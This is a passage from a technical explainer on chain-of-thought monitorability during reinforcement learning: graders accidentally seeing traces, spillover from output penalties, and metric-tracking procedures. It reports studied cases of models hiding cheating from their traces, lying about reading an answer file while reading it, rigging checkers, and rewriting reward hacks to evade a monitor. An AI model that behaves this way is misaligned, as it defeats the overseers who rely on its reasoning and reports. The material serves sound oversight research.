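or about one in 67,000. (The review prints 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high.) Over the whole run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals, because within the affected trajectories every mention costs it reward.

Comparing the graders would probably not reveal this. Redwood supposes that two graders without access to the trace might disagree on 3% of rollouts just because their prompts differ. If access raised that to 3.1%, OpenAI would need roughly 230,000 rollouts in each comparison for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If access raised it to 4%, about 2,600 would be enough.

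The monitorability score would probably miss it too, since the rest of the trace would be as informative as before. Redwood expects that such a model's trace would still reveal any attempt to do something damaging. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals.

Whether so few trajectories could teach a model anything depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Redwood guesses that the run used ten trillion tokens. If so, with the corrected product, the rare effect would involve 150 million tokens instead of 1.5 billion. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because 150 million tokens is still 10,000 traces of 15,000 tokens each. Researchers have changed what small models write with about 10,000 much simpler episodes.

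OpenAI's report also describes experiments that deliberately applied pressure to traces. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI examined, including how confident the traces sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties but points out that rare admissions might respond differently. It estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed such admissions.

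The developer can check more directly if it still has checkpoints from before the exposure. If 0.1% of traces contain a mention, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding ten mentions in 10,000 traces from the earlier checkpoint and none in 10,000 from the later one would be strong evidence of a change, though not of its cause.

### Spillover from rewards on the output

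Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't fully protect it. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a 2025 research note from the MATS training programme, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model with RL that penalized only the final output. In one puzzle, the model was penalized for using the word "detector" in its output. The word also became less frequent in the traces, and in some runs it disappeared from them.

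In another task, the model could succeed only by cheating, either by reading the stored answer or by changing the checking program so that it always passed. Penalizing the phrase "ground truth" in the model's output nearly eliminated it from the traces too, but the model still looked up the answer just as successfully. The researchers then replaced the word penalty with a language-model judge that penalized any mention of reading the answer file. Such mentions declined in both the output and the traces, and in most rollouts the model claimed that it couldn't read the file while reading it.

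This spillover likely happens in two ways. First, the same weights produce the trace and the output, so a habit learned in one can appear in the other. Second, the output depends on the trace before it. Suppose training subtracts 0.5 from the reward when the output contains a certain word, and the output contains that word 60% of the time when the trace does and 10% of the time otherwise. Rollouts whose traces contain the word then lose 0.30 reward on average, while the others lose 0.05. Training therefore favours traces without the word, even though no grader reads them.

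To block the first route, the researchers trained one model to write the traces and another to write the outputs. This sometimes kept the word in the trace, but the results varied widely between runs, which could mean the second route was still open.

These are toy tasks, and the judge penalty lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. This drop may shrink with more training. One run four times as long reached 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% for the shorter ones. Zhou and Tao cite a 2026 paper by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which the effect also carried over to other tasks.

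Large models show hints of something similar. In a test that instructs the model to pursue a secret side task, Opus 4.5 mentioned that task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic suggests two possible causes: Opus 4.6 was first trained on traces from earlier Claude models, and it sometimes writes reasoning-like text in its answers, where graders can see it. The 8% error, which Anthropic disclosed later, is a third possible cause. The system card also reports that paraphrasing the model's traces did not make them less useful for training in mathematics, but that test is designed to detect hidden codes and would not catch a trace that simply leaves something out.

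Redwood concludes in both of its posts that spillover and inherited traces may matter more than the accidents. That seems right for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the exposure was small, but it's less obvious for Mythos Preview, where it affected 8% of episodes.

### Whether to penalize form at all

One reason to use mild penalties on form is that traces can become unreadable without them. An English-only monitor can extract little from a trace that drifts into another language or consists of a loop. DeepSeek's comparison is the best practical evidence for these penalties, because the language reward kept traces consistent with little or no loss of accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues' results also give a reason to expect that the penalties won't lead the model to hide its plans, since a rule about language or repetition doesn't restrict which plans it may describe.

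One argument against any penalty is that it is hard to keep mild. GRPO can turn a tiny deduction into a full-sized advantage, as with R1's language reward, so a small coefficient limits the pressure less than it appears to.

The best experimental evidence on this side concerns the KL penalty, which few developers think of as acting on the trace. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models in a coding environment with known loopholes. The models learned to use the loopholes despite being told not to. Their traces matched what they did when they were trained without a KL penalty, but not when they were trained with one. A plausible explanation is that the starting model rarely writes about cheating, so the KL penalty discourages such text while the reward still reinforces the cheating itself.

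That comparison involves only two runs, and Zhou and Tao describe earlier experiments in which a stronger KL penalty, combined with a stronger penalty from a monitor, led to honest behaviour. But the comparison does show that "no pressure on the trace" is a stricter rule than it sounds, because many RL recipes in use apply a KL penalty to every token, including those in the trace.

On this evidence, the content of the penalty matters more than its size. A program that counts scripts or repeated sequences doesn't distinguish an admission of cheating from any other sentence, so it gives the model little reason to hide one. A language model asked whether the reasoning looks acceptable can make that distinction, and may still do so when instructed to judge only clarity. A developer who wants readable traces can defensibly use the first kind of penalty, provided that another metric still measures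 readability. Using a language model as the judge recreates the conditions of the 2025 experiment.

### Practice in late 2026

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the trace. Such a rule still needs the detection system, because the earlier exposure in the GPT-5.4 case was also unintended. OpenAI has added monitorability results to the system cards of older models, back to o3, and released many of the evaluations so other developers can report the same scores.

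Anthropic says it does not train against monitors that read traces or activations, with two exceptions. One is the technical error, and the other is that some fine-tuning data came from transcripts of earlier models, selected by filters that could read the reasoning. Anthropic has also tested its RL monitoring against deliberate evasion. The monitoring detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. When Mythos Preview rewrote detectable examples once to make them less conspicuous, all of them still counted as severe. When it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% no longer did. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because the model never trains against the monitor, which is true only as long as the monitor stays out of the reward.

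Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, disclose less. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* found that many don't say how much pressure they put on the reasoning trace, while the developer of MiniMax-M1 states that it trained against the trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends common standards for measuring monitorability and wants developers to use the results in decisions about training and release.

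## Tracking the metrics without training on them

A developer can put training pressure on the metrics even when the trace is kept out of the reward. Rolling back a run because repetition has risen, or releasing the checkpoint with the tidiest traces, selects for traces that score well. This pressure is usually far weaker than that from a reward term, and the developer can keep it weak by deciding before the run what each metric is for.

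### Fixing the probe set and the baseline

The developer first fixes the probe set, temperature, length cap, sampling engine and grader prompt, and reruns an old checkpoint if any of these has to change mid-run. Some prompts can come from the monitorability evaluations OpenAI has released, but public prompts may leak into later training data, so the probe set needs private ones too.

Library defaults run evaluations and save checkpoints too rarely for this purpose. According to Prime Intellect's *Training*, the manual for the company's open RL library, the default is to evaluate every 100 steps, which gives five readings in a 500-step run. Verma's fastest collapse took 30 steps, so it could fall between two evaluations. The library also saves no checkpoints by default, and if the developer turns them on without setting an interval, it saves only one at the end. Finding out when a fault began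 requires weights from before it. One of the manual's examples saves a checkpoint every 25 steps and permanently keeps those from every hundredth step.

The same manual lists reward, length, truncation, entropy and the mismatch between sampler and trainer among its important metrics. It does not list language mixing, repetition or grader disagreement, so the developer has to add those.

The next step is to set a baseline range for each metric, using early checkpoints where accuracy was rising and people had read some traces and found them sound. Without that reading, an exploit present from the start would become part of the baseline.

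A band estimated from a few checkpoints has to be wider than one based on the metric's true mean and standard deviation. If a metric is normally distributed and both values are known, 1% of healthy readings fall more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer estimates both from eight checkpoints, about 3% of healthy readings exceed that limit. Raising the limit to 3.2 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean brings the figure back to 1%.

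Bands work well for metrics that should stay flat, such as the repetition and false-pass rates. Entropy often falls steeply even in successful runs, so the curve from an earlier healthy run with the same settings is a better comparison than a band.

A fixed threshold copied from another training setup can be worse than no threshold. *Entropy collapse*, a manual page for a training monitor, describes a rule that skips the first 20 steps, then issues a warning after 25 consecutive steps with entropy below 1.0 and a critical alarm after 50. Verma's version 5 was stable, but its entropy started at about 0.73, so it would have set off the critical alarm at about step 70. In Verma's first run on software bugs, the outputs had already collapsed by step 30, 15 steps before the rule could have issued a warning.

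### Reading metrics in pairs

A worrying change in a single metric usually has a possible innocent explanation, so the developer should plot each metric with a second one that can rule that explanation out. Verma's "reward up, eval down" is the most useful pair. For length, von Csefalvay suggests tracking its correlation with reward within each group, and comparing the rewards of truncated and finished rollouts. If longer rollouts get higher rewards on the same prompt, training will probably lengthen the traces, regardless of the current trend in average length. Length fell by about half in Jin and colleagues' healthiest code run, so von Csefalvay's claim that a steady drift in length almost always indicates reward hacking is too strong.

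Von Csefalvay's example code warns when the average standard deviation of rewards within groups drops below 0.05. With 16 rollouts per group and rewards of 0 or 1, the smallest nonzero standard deviation a group can have is 0.24. An average below 0.05 therefore means that in at least 79% of groups, every rollout got the same reward. Plotting this average alongside the average reward shows whether those groups are mostly right or wrong.

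### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose five metrics each have a 1% chance of crossing their limits at a healthy checkpoint. Over 100 checkpoints there are 500 readings, so the developer should expect five false alarms. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.3% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If the limits are too narrow because they were set from eight checkpoints, the expected number of false alarms is about 16.

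Requiring two consecutive breaches of the same limit cuts the expected number of false alarms to 0.05 for the whole run (5 × 99 × 0.01²) if readings are independent. But neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so their readings aren't independent. If a breach has a 50% chance of recurring at the next checkpoint, the rule still gives about 1.2 per run.

Waiting for a second breach delays the alarm by one interval. The developer can avoid some of this delay by rerunning the probe set on the same checkpoint with fresh samples. The rerun will usually clear a breach caused by sampling noise but not one caused by a real change. For metrics that the trainer logs at every step, such as length, requiring five or ten consecutive breaches causes much less delay.

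### Counting rare tokens

Very low rates, such as those of non-Latin script in OpenAI's models, need separate treatment. A sample of 100,000 tokens should contain about 16 non-Latin tokens at GPT-5's rate of 0.016%, and about 550 at GPT-5.3-Codex's rate of 0.55%. If the tokens occurred independently, the 95% interval around 550 would be about 504 to 596, or 0.50% to 0.60%.

They don't occur independently, because a trace that has slipped into another script tends to stay there for a while. The developer should therefore calculate the uncertainty over traces. If trace $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, of which $x_i$ are in another script, and there are $m$ traces with an average length of $\bar n$ and an overall rate of $\hat r$, the standard error is

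$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\bar n}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i - \hat r\,n_i)^2}{m(m-1)}}$$

Suppose the sample has 100 traces of 1,000 tokens each, and the 550 tokens all come from 11 of those traces, 50 from each. The standard error is then 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.02 if the tokens were independent, and the interval widens to between 0.24% and 0.86%. If the traces include several attempts at the same prompt, the developer should add up $x_i$ and $n_i$ for each prompt and use the prompts as the units.

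Clustering matters even more at the lower rate. With bursts of 50 tokens, a rate of 0.016% means that about one trace in 310 contains a burst, so a sample of 100 traces would contain no foreign script 73% of the time. A count of zero in 100 traces is compatible with up to 3% of traces having a burst, which is a token rate of 0.15%, so the developer can't conclude from it that the rate is zero.

A rise from 0.016% to 0.55% would still be easy to see, because the expected number of affected traces would go from 0.3 to 11. Detecting a doubling from 0.016% with 80% probability would take about 7,000 traces at each checkpoint. For most developers, an alarm for small changes in a rate this low isn't worth the extra sampling.

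### Reading traces and writing the rule

People should read a random sample of traces as well as the flagged ones, because flagged traces can only show problems that a metric already detects. Fifty random traces have a 92% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 5% of traces, but only a 39% chance if it affects 1%. Mixing the two sets and hiding the flags keeps readers from simply confirming what the metric found.

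Before the run, the developer also writes down what each alarm triggers. A reasonable rule is that a single breach leads to a rerun of the probe set, and a second consecutive breach pauses training until someone finds the cause. The rule should also forbid changing a threshold during the run, because that makes it easy to silence a correct alarm. *Entropy collapse* advises lowering the threshold if a healthy model sets off the alarm, which is sensible between runs.

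Developers can respond to some alarms without changing training. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes a decline in monitorability as a critical warning that developers should begin to rely less on reading traces. A developer could then add checks on the model's actions, which puts no training pressure on the traces.

### Indirect ways of training on a metric

A developer can influence a metric through any decision that depends on it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay from March 2025, argues that such decisions do much less damage than a reward term. In its example, 10% of training recipes produce an aligned model, one that behaves as its designers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, so out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. A developer who discards every failing model and tries another recipe therefore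 ends up with an aligned model half the time.

If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, the chance probably stays near 10%. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the assumptions, the 10% is a judgement about how training would go, as the essay acknowledges.

Discarding models is expensive, though, because only 18% pass, so the developer needs between five and six full runs on average to get one that does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, adds that training on a test can also raise the share of good models. If it raised the share from 10% to 60% and made the test worthless, the developer would still have a 60% chance of a good model, compared with 50% from discarding the models that fail. The reply also notes that recipes from the same people tend to fail together, so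 each failure should lower confidence in the rest.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should be more open to training on measures of reasoning health, though it accepts that this partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues instead that developers should train only on the final output and use any optimization pressure from a monitor sparingly.

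The reply's condition seems plausible for language consistency, where DeepSeek's reward made traces more readable with little loss in performance. It is much less plausible for a monitor for cheating, given the results of OpenAI's 2025 experiment.

Bits give a rough way to compare the routes. Choosing one of 32 checkpoints can pass at most 5 bits (log₂ 32) of information from the metric to the final weights. The table gives the same limit for other decisions, using invented sizes except where a model is named.

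| Route | Example | Most information passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning settings | Keep the best of 20 runs | 4.3 bits |
| Choosing a checkpoint | Release one of 32 | 5 bits |
| Early stopping | Stop at any of 100 checkpoints | 6.6 bits |
| Filtering training data | Drop 10% of 600,000 traces | About 280,000 bits |
| Reusing rollouts | Keep the best of 8 for 100,000 prompts | 300,000 bits |
| Reward term | One pass-or-fail flag for each of R1-Zero's rollouts | 5.3 million bits |

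These are upper bounds and don't measure damage. They show that filtering and reuse are closer to adding a reward term than to choosing a checkpoint, especially since the next model trains on every token that survives the filter. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accident raises a related worry that fine-tuning on any set of presentable traces might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the model that wrote them was completely candid.

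Choosing among checkpoints can't create a style of reasoning that none of them has, whereas a reward term can build one up over thousands of updates. If legibility scores are independent and normally distributed across checkpoints, the best of 32 will on average score about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If half of the variance is measurement noise, half of that gain will on average disappear when the developer measures the chosen checkpoint again.

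The difference shrinks if the developer chooses repeatedly. Suppose they split the run into four copies every 25 steps and continue from the copy with the lowest repetition rate. Each choice passes at most 2 bits of information into the run, so 20 rounds pass at most 40. Because each round starts from the copy chosen in the previous one, this is a slow form of training on repetition, even though no grader uses the repetition rate.

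### When a remedy becomes a reward

A team can also respond to an alarm by rewarding the model for the metric itself. *Entropy collapse* suggests cutting the learning rate by a factor of five, raising the KL penalty or increasing the entropy bonus. It says that cutting the learning rate almost always rescues the run, but gives no data. That remedy also leaves entropy usable as a metric, because it doesn't reward the model directly for entropy as the bonus does.

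Some libraries train on a metric from the first step. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, its trainer for RLOO, an alternative to GRPO, subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. In Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, the GRPO setting has an optional length penalty, and the default loss penalizes the gap between the current policy and the one that generated the rollouts. Prime Intellect also recommends watching that gap for early signs of collapse. The gap penalty's coefficient is only 0.001, so the gap probably still gives a useful warning, but a flat curve is weaker evidence of stability than it would be without the penalty.

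A weak reward effect matters more in a larger run, and Redwood Research guesses that its influence grows linearly with the number of rollouts. If access to the trace accounts for a ten-thousandth of the standard deviation of the reward, training on $N$ rollouts would change the traces about as much as training on $N/10{,}000$ rollouts whose reward depended only on the trace. For a run of R1-Zero's size, that is about 530 rollouts. Redwood says it knows of no strong evidence against this guess, but that alone is not evidence for it.

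### Keeping some metrics out of every decision

The most direct safeguard is to hold back one or two metrics. The developer computes them at every checkpoint but doesn't look at them until the run is over, and never uses them to choose settings, data or a checkpoint. If a held-back metric looks bad while the others look good, the others have probably stopped being informative, and the developer can reject the model. But if the developer adjusts the recipe until the held-back metric improves, they have started to train on it and need a new one for the next run.

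A held-back metric also has to differ enough from the metrics used in training. If the developer penalizes repeated four-word sequences, a count of repeated five-word sequences adds almost nothing, because a model that avoids the first also avoids the second. A reader's judgement of whether the trace makes progress would be more independent. A developer could test how independent two metrics are by training a small model against one and measuring how much worse the other becomes at detecting the same fault.

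The code that assembles the grader's input should receive only the final answer, so that the trace can never reach the grader. Code that receives the whole rollout and deletes the reasoning will fail when the model omits the end-of-reasoning marker.

An automated scan can then test whether the trace reaches the grader. After each rollout finishes, the program inserts a random string into the stored trace and searches everything sent to the grader for that string. A random string is more reliable to search for than the trace's own words, which the model may legitimately repeat in its answer. The scan also avoids the noise in language-model verdicts because it checks the grader's input rather than its scores.

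If a grader has already seen traces, the developer needs to estimate how much they affected the reward. Redwood Research suggests scoring the same rollouts with and without the trace, averaging over several grader prompts, and dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the reward. Increases and decreases in reward can cancel out in the average, so the developer should also report the spread of the differences. Redwood guesses that the effect scales linearly, so a million rollouts with a spread of 1% of the reward's standard deviation would be equivalent to 10,000 rollouts with a spread of 100%.

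When an alarm reveals a fault, the developer should repair the grader or the task and leave the symptom out of the reward. When one developer penalized repetition in the ARC puzzle model, the model produced gibberish. Repairing a grader can be justified without the metric, because anyone can verify that the old grader passed wrong answers.

### An invented run of 500 steps

In this invented example, a 7-billion-parameter model learns to solve mathematical word problems, and a language-model judge compares each final answer with the correct one. Every 25 steps, the developer runs 200 probe problems four times each and regrades the answers with a program that accepts only one exact number. The developer sets the limits from the first eight checkpoints. The program is the independent grader here, so the false-pass rate is the share of the answers it rejects that the judge accepted.

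| Step | Judge passes | Program passes | False-pass rate | Entropy (nats) | Median length | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53% | 52% | 4% | 0.44 | 2,200 | 1.4% |
| 225 | 54% | 53% | 5% | 0.43 | 2,180 | 1.5% |
| 250 | 57% | 54% | 9% | 0.42 | 2,150 | 1.4% |
| 275 | 59% | 53% | 14% | 0.43 | 2,090 | 1.5% |
| Limit | – | – | 8.5% | 0.33 (lower) | 1,700 to 2,700 | 2.2% |

At step 250 the false-pass rate crosses its limit. The developer reruns the probe set with fresh samples and gets 10%, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause. Training continues to step 275, where the rate is 14% and the run pauses under the written rule. No other metric has crossed its limit, and the judge's pass rate, taken alone, looks like steady progress.

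The developer first reruns the step-200 checkpoint with the current engine and judge. The false-pass rate is still 4%, which rules out a change in the software. The prompts haven't changed either, so the model must have changed.

Next, two people read the 53 false passes from step 275 mixed with 50 random rollouts. The final answer contains two numbers, such as "12, or 15 with tax", in 41 of the false passes and 4 of the random rollouts. The reasoning is fluent and reaches both numbers by ordinary steps, which explains why the trace metrics stayed flat.

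To test this explanation, the developer takes 100 wrong answers and adds the correct number as an alternative. The judge passes 84 of them. When the developer adds another wrong number instead, the judge passes 3. So the judge accepts an answer if the correct number appears anywhere in it.

The developer has a program reject any final answer with more than one value before the judge sees it. The model could evade a penalty on the word "or" by putting the second number in brackets. In stored rollouts, two-number answers made up 1% of the total at step 200 and 3% at step 225, so the developer resumes training from step 200. At step 500, the developer looks at the held-back metrics for the first time.

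### Costs and missing evidence

The probe set in this example uses 16,000 rollouts over the run. If training uses 512 rollouts per step, or 256,000 in total, the probes add about 6% to the sampling. Going back from step 275 to step 200 discards 38,400 training rollouts, more than twice the number used by all the probes. More frequent probes can therefore easily save more rollouts than they add if they catch a problem earlier.

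Reading the traces takes more time. At three minutes per trace, reading 50 random traces at each of the 20 checkpoints takes 50 hours. Reading 50 every 100 steps instead takes 12.5 hours, and the developer can still read flagged traces whenever an alarm goes off.

The statistics in this procedure are standard, but its effect on real runs is mostly untested. Experiments support keeping monitors out of the reward, but the claim that using them to choose checkpoints does little harm rests on an argument and experience with validation sets in ordinary machine learning. How many consecutive breaches to require is a guess, and so is how long a held-back metric stays informative when a team reuses its recipes for several models.

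A developer could test the effect of selection fairly inexpensively by training 20 small models with the same reward and, in half of the runs, returning to an earlier checkpoint whenever repetition rose. If those ten models ended with low repetition rates but people found their traces just as circular as the others', rollbacks alone would have made the metric unreliable.
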